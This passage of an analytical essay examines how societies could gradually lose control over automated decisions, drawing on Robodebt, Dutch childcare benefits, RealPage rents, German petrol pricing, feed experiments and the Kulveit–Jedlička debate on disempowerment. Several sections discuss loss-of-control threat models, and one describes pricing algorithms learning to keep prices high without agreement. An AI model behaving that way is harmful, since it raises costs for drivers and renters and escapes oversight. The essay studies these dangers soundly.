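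Paying compensation has taken much longer. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A\$475 million in June 2026, and people who asked for an individual assessment should start to receive their money in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the mass notices began. Reuters (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A\$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A\$1.7 billion over five years. The commission also found that the scheme had caused multiple suicides, a harm that repayment cannot undo.

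Robodebt is good evidence that a government can abandon a large automated system, but it was in several ways an easy case. The government could stop the reviews without needing thousands of officers to carry them on by hand, and the commission thought the old manual checks had probably found most of the overpaid money anyway. Stopping a service that pays benefits, by contrast, would leave people unpaid. A judge could also understand income averaging in a few minutes. If a learned model had produced the debts, the student would have had a harder time showing what was wrong with hers. A benefits department also has no rivals that could undercut it once it gave up the automated system.

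It is less clear that Australians regained authority over automated decisions in general. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider creating a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The framework would include a clear path to review and rules open to independent experts. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed. It says people who appeal newer automated assessments can get only another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is right, reviewers can reject a decision but not replace it with their own.

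Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the department of social services to seek outside legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is a little more positive, arguing that the reforms protect individuals better and show some untested promise against wider harms, but do little about the structural causes. The commission's preface similarly says that preventing another Robodebt will depend on the will of the government of the day.

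### Suppliers that fail together

An office that switches supplier gains little if the new service makes the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were most strongly correlated among the largest and most accurate models, and were still correlated between models from different companies or with different architectures. Some agreement is unavoidable, because some wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one, and even models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. But 60% is high enough to matter. A benefits office that drops a program because it misreads seasonal workers' payslips could find that the next program misreads them too.

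Competing products can also run on the same model, or on computers rented from the same company. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia interrupted banks, messaging apps and games in several countries for hours. The fault was in cloud computing, not AI, but AI services rent the same kind of capacity. A customer with several suppliers could lose them all at once if those suppliers relied on the same data centres.

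Shared dependence also makes it harder to return work to people. If only one city's service failed, an office there with no clerks might borrow trainers from a neighbouring city. But if every city used the same model and lost it in the same week, they would all need the same few trainers.

### What it costs to keep a way back

The benefits office can recover faster by keeping more clerks. Here is how long it would take to reach 1,500 clerks if none left, counting in whole half-years and assuming each clerk costs \$50,000 a year.

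| Clerks kept | Yearly cost | Time to reach 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | never |
| 50 | \$2.5 million | 24 months |
| 56 | \$2.8 million | 18 months |
| 167 | \$8.4 million | 12 months |
| 500 | \$25 million | 6 months |

A full staff would cost \$75 million, and the office could cut its recovery time to a year for about 11% of that. Cutting it to six months would cost three times as much. If 167 clerks decided a random 11% of cases by hand, the office would also learn how often the service was wrong. But software could do the same work almost for free, so the retained staff would be an obvious target in every budget for a finance director looking for savings.

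Practice without the system is cheaper, and experts quoted by The Decoder recommend it for doctors, along with monitoring of their performance. But practice alone may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on some days throughout the three months and still found fewer adenomas. Practice may work better if somebody measures the results and tells the doctors.

Practising without AI also leads to worse results if the AI works well. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a hospital that did one colonoscopy in ten without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand. The benefits office couldn't run a full rehearsal, because 50 clerks can handle only one case in thirty. It could rehearse with a single district, which would at least show which other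 programs stopped working.

Expiry dates require whoever wants to keep a service to justify renewing it. Zhou's own endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found no significant difference in detection (40.1% with it, 41.8% without), and didn't continue. Stopping caused little disruption because nobody had yet reorganised the work around the system. For a city, expiry dates have drawbacks, including the work of collecting evidence for each renewal and higher prices from suppliers who can't count on a long contract.

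An expiry date also doesn't help much if the office can't do without the service when the date arrives. With 50 clerks, the office would need two years to carry out a decision not to renew, so a council that votes a month before the date has to renew. To have a choice, the council would have to vote two years ahead, or keep 500 clerks and vote six months ahead. In Robodebt's case, officials would have had to answer the legal question again at a renewal date, but they might have given the same false answer. This is presumably why the commission also recommended attaching the legal advice itself to proposals for new policies.

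Portability rules would require suppliers to hand over files, past decisions and settings in a form that a competitor can use. Suppliers would have to build export tools and agree on a common format, which could take years and make new features harder to add. Moving people's files between companies would also create privacy risks. Portability would make it much easier to switch suppliers, but it would not bring the office closer to doing the work itself unless its staff could also use the records. A clerk who had the rules for a program like Robodebt could apply them by hand or notice that they were wrong. But publishing every parameter of a fraud score learned from millions of files would not give the clerk a rule to apply.

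## Whether people would notice and resist

A city can keep clerks in reserve or put expiry dates on its software, but it will pay for neither unless someone on the council thinks there is a danger to guard against. If the city's AI services all work as promised, that danger might never become as obvious to the council as it would if an agent refused an order.

### Why the loss is hard to see

Suppose the benefits office buys ten services in ten years, and each takes over a tenth of whatever judgement caseworkers still exercise. The share they have left is then

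$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

The council has a sensible rule that it debates any purchase that would remove more than 15% of the staff's remaining judgement. No single purchase does, so the council never holds a debate, even though caseworkers have lost about two-thirds of their judgement in total. If it had measured the total loss since the start each year, it would have held a debate after the second purchase, when the loss reached 19%.

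Each purchase also has a visible benefit for the buyer, such as a shorter queue, while much of the harm appears only once the services work together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control at the scale of humanity as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. Humanity has no central authority and no agreed objectives, so nobody is responsible for assessing the combined effect of these delegations.

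Responsibility is also divided. Suppose an office uses an AI service to score applications and wrongly refuses a widower's. The caseworker followed the score, the manager bought a product that other cities use, the supplier met the specification, and the council only set the budget. All four may have done their jobs properly. The widower can complain to any of them, but none decided that the office should treat people like him this way.

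Prosperity could also hide people's loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Voters in such a state would have few grievances, so a politician would have trouble getting them to worry about their declining influence.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that feeds ranked by engagement push sudden, emotional events ahead of slow risks, so officials respond to the latest outrage and put off structural repairs. That seems right about slow risks in general, but a slow failure can also produce a sudden scandal, as Robodebt did, and the same feeds will then spread it.

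### The case that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as spectators. He says their account includes feedback that reinforces disempowerment but omits feedback that would slow it. He calls the account technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technology as the main force and society as something technology acts on.

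People respond to what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a company blames AI for layoffs that really followed a bad investment, the public may turn against AI. Jedlička thinks such interpretations can become movements when organisations take them up. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising.

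He also expects conflict between groups. Employees and suppliers of AI companies would have reason to defend the industry, while people who had lost jobs or autonomy might form a movement against it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger worker protection and a tradition of regulating markets, the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore thinks diverging paths are more likely than a loss that is both global and permanent.

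Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI change society enough to change how AI develops. If many people believed a warning about AI, their response could then prevent the predicted outcome.

His criticism is fair to what Kulveit and colleagues model, but it slightly overlooks their wider discussion. They describe how societies slowly developed "cultural antibodies" to spam and online radicalisation, and they propose taxes, oversight rules and stronger democratic procedures. But these are mostly recommendations, and their account rarely includes people demanding such measures out of anger.

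The historical examples only partly support Jedlička's argument. The textile workers noticed, organised and fought, but factories still adopted the machines. He acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He makes a good case that the process would not be smooth, but this doesn't show that people would keep control.

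### Whether resistance weakens as delegation grows

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "Not necessarily." In their account, one loss leads to another, so companies could use their growing wealth to weaken the state and the culture that people would need in order to resist. A state with AI surveillance might also predict and prevent protests.

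A small model with invented numbers makes the disagreement clearer. Let $x$ be the share of a city's decisions that software makes. Each year, institutions hand over a further share $g$, and people who object win back a fraction $k$ of what software already decides:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g - kx.$$

If institutions hand over $g$ percentage points a year and people win back a fraction $k$ of the delegated total each year, delegation levels off at $g/k$ percent. For example, if institutions hand over four points a year and people win back a tenth of the total, delegation levels off at 40%. Jedlička finds this kind of feedback missing.

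The reply amounts to saying that $k$ shrinks as $x$ grows, because people lose the wages, strikes and sympathetic officials that made their objections effective. If it shrinks in proportion to the share of decisions people still make, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g - k(1-x)x.$$

People can now win back at most $k/4$ a year, or 2.5 points. If delegation grows by four points a year, it never levels off. At two points it levels off at about 28%, but if a crisis pushed it past 72%, people could no longer bring it back down and software would eventually make every decision. So the outcome depends on whether people resist, how strongly, and whether they do so early.

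### A buyer, a purpose and a contract

Services should be easier to regulate than a general agent because each one has a buyer, a stated purpose and a contract. A legislature can ban a purpose, require a test before purchase or let the person harmed sue the buyer. An inspector can start with the invoice to find out who is responsible for a fraud score.

But the contract covers only what one service does for one buyer. Some harms arise from interactions between services that different people bought for ordinary reasons, and pricing software is the best-documented example. It does a single narrow task but often acts without human approval, so it falls somewhere between the translator and the agent.

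### Petrol prices

Economists first showed in simulations that pricing programs could keep prices high without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the present and future profit from charging price $a$ after recent prices $s$. When it has charged a price, it updates one entry:

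$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just made, $s'$ is the new set of recent prices, $\delta$ is the weight on later profit, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it revises its estimates. Nothing in the formula is about cooperating with a rival.

Even so, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Prices fell as the number of firms rose, but stayed substantially above the competitive level with three or four. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, so the experiment showed that this outcome is possible but gave little indication of how quickly it could happen in a real market.

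AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adopting it raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes appeared within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Adopters might differ from other stations anyway, so they used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's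 effect. They estimated that the software raised margins by about 15% on average.

The estimate for small markets where every station adopted was almost 40% in that summary and 30% in MSI (2024), a webinar announcement from a marketing research institute. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. After adoption, stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with their own.

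A fuel station has little reason to cut its price if its rival will quickly match the cut. Suppose two stations each make €1,000 a day at a high price, and one could double that by undercutting the other. If the rival takes a week to respond, the undercutter gains €7,000. If the rival's software responds in ten minutes, the undercutter gains about €7, and then both stations earn less than before. Prices therefore stay high, and drivers pay more even though each owner's program works well.

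Economists noticed the pattern, and could do so only because Germany requires stations to disclose their prices. The same disclosure lets the software track competitors' prices constantly. The summary appeared about six years after the software arrived, and drivers could hardly have found the pattern themselves. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved. In most countries, a station that buys the software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise, because the legal test is whether competitors communicated. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities find out which stations use which software, and test the programs in simulated markets.

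### Rents

American renters had more evidence to act on, because the landlords had contracts with a common supplier, RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage collected private data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used them to recommend prices to those landlords. It also alleges that rules called guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings for users of the software.

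ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported on RealPage's software in 2022. Renters soon sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, and the Justice Department brought its own case in August 2024. A federal judge approved a settlement of the government's case in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

Under its antitrust settlement with the DOJ, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, with limited exceptions, and may train its models only on data that is at least a year old and doesn't come from active leases. It can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and a landlord who wants to accept recommendations automatically has to set the conditions individually. A monitor will check compliance for three years. But RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, and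 The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company had already made some of the changes.

A court in Tennessee approved a separate group of settlements in October 2026 that gives renters nearly \$360 million, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who was right. The settlements cover leases going back to October 2018, eight years before the approval.

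Critics of the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage and advisers to landlords agree that it leaves a lot of room for algorithmic pricing. One critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* thought it would encourage algorithmic price-fixing across the economy. The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* told landlords that they could carry on mostly as usual. However, WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina continued its own case, and that Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had paid several states \$7 million and agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents.

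The rent case supports the argument about contracts, because lawyers could trace licences and shared data to particular companies. The petrol case shows the argument's limit. If every landlord had bought a different program trained on public prices, rents might still have risen, but the renters' lawyers would have had much less evidence to find.

### Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to estimate how likely each claim for childcare benefit was to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. An official then reviewed the high-scoring claims, but received no information about why they had scored high. The authority stopped many parents' payments. Under its strict reading of the law, a parent with one missing receipt or signature could have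 to repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. That rule was older than the algorithm and caused much of the damage, but the algorithm affected which parents faced it.

The parents noticed first, because they received the bills, but many thought they were the only ones with a problem. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began to see a pattern in 2014 among families who used the same childminding agency. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families, and a lawyer at the authority wrote a memo advising compensation, but managers did not act on it. Two journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule it had upheld for years.

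A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and judges had all contributed to the injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. The state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority.

Both sides can use this case. The divided responsibility, the reviewers who could not properly review and the years of delay fit the argument about hidden losses. But the interpretation and mobilisation that Jedlička describes also occurred, and they brought down a government. The prime minister's party still won the election two months later and he returned to office, so the scandal left much of the political order unchanged. The resistance also relied on people with clear injuries. If the algorithm had only made benefits slightly harder for everyone to get, there might have been no pattern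 for a lawyer to find.

### Feeds and words

Cultural change doesn't directly cost anyone money, so researchers have to look for it, for example by changing what social media users see. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

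More worryingly, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports that in a seven-week experiment in 2023, users who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Users who switched the other way didn't move back. The ranked feed can be turned off with one click, but people who did so kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. The change was limited, as the experiment found no significant effect on party loyalty.

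Independent researchers can also alter a feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show X users fewer posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents. After ten days, users felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect was small and the trial was short, but the study shows how outsiders could detect a feed's effects on its readers.

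AI also affects the words people use. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that speakers in recorded academic talks used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release, though some may have been reading from scripts it had helped write. People have always picked up words from books and television, so a new vocabulary is not a loss of control. The finding matters mainly because hardly any speaker would have noticed the influence.

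Later events partly support Jedlička. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that models also favour, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. People reacted to the word they recognised, and some may only have removed it from text that a model still wrote.

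### Measuring human influence

Waiting for a scandal is a slow way to detect a loss of influence, and the labour share is also a late indicator. Kulveit and colleagues propose several more direct measures, but the data for them are mostly poor, and each measure could be misleading.

| Proposed measure | Nearest available data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Surveys of AI use, which count firms and not decisions | A landlord who accepts every recommended rent still counts as the decision-maker |
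| AI spending that nobody supervises | Payment and trading records, which firms rarely publish | Automated share trading would swell the total even where banks limit it tightly, while a fraud score spends nothing |
| Share of popular content that AI makes | Estimates from detection software | It misses human posts that AI selects, and it may count pages that few people read |
| Complexity of laws | Length and structure of published statutes | Legislators wrote baffling laws long before AI, and AI can make a long law easier to use |

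Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI produced about half of new web articles, but found that these articles appeared much less often in search results. AI-written articles could therefore be a small part of what people read.

Some governments also publish lists of the algorithms they use, as the Netherlands has since 2022. Such a list helps journalists and lawyers work out what to ask. It can't show how often officials reject a program's advice, and counting its entries would give a program that schedules building repairs the same weight as one used to investigate parents for fraud.

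These measures would also become less reliable if governments attached penalties to them. A firm that had to keep AI decisions below a tenth of its total could hire someone to sign off on the AI decisions above that limit. Tests with planted errors would be harder to pass this way, because the signer would have to catch the errors.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's part in lobbying, which might be more informative. Their reply to people like Jedlička depends on economic power turning into political power, which is what makes $k$ fall in the model. American companies already disclose what they spend on lobbying, so researchers could compare that with the rules that legislatures pass or abandon. The comparison would be difficult, since a company may lobby hardest when it expects to lose.

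Another useful figure would be the time between the first harm and its correction. In the Dutch case, the court changed course about six years after the algorithm's introduction. If such delays grew as governments automated more, that would be evidence for Kulveit's side, while shorter delays would suggest that people were learning to recognise these failures.

### The right to contest a decision

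The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions needed for a contract and those made with explicit consent, but in those two cases people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation can add an official who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A Dutch parent could use that reasoning today against a risk score that officials followed closely, if the parent knew about the score.

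The AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits and scoring people's credit. Those who build or use these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare but leaves people without these protections while offices continue to automate.

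Both laws work best for decisions about an identifiable person, such as a refused application, which the applicant can contest. A driver who pays three cents more for petrol has no such decision to contest, and neither does someone whose feed has gradually changed which activists they follow. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, but the experiment on X suggests that switching to it may not undo the effects of having used the ranked version.

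### Opposition so far

Organised opposition already exists. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes against the development of advanced AI, attempts to poison the data that companies use for training, and strikes in the creative industries over AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. The Commonwealth Bank's union had similar success on a smaller scale by going to a workplace tribunal.

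Residents have also organised against the data centres that AI runs in. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted \$64 billion of American projects that local opposition had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Many residents were worried about electricity prices, water and noise, and would have objected to any large industrial building, but their protests can still slow AI's spread.

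This opposition responds to things people can see, such as a lost job, a chatbot's script or a construction site. Nobody has gone on strike over software that reads documents in a benefits office. The opposition also relies on leverage that people still have. The screenwriters could stop production because studios needed scripts that software couldn't yet write well enough. Their success supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but it doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues' warning. The contracts and laws that people win now will matter most if they can still be enforced when strikes would no longer hurt employers.
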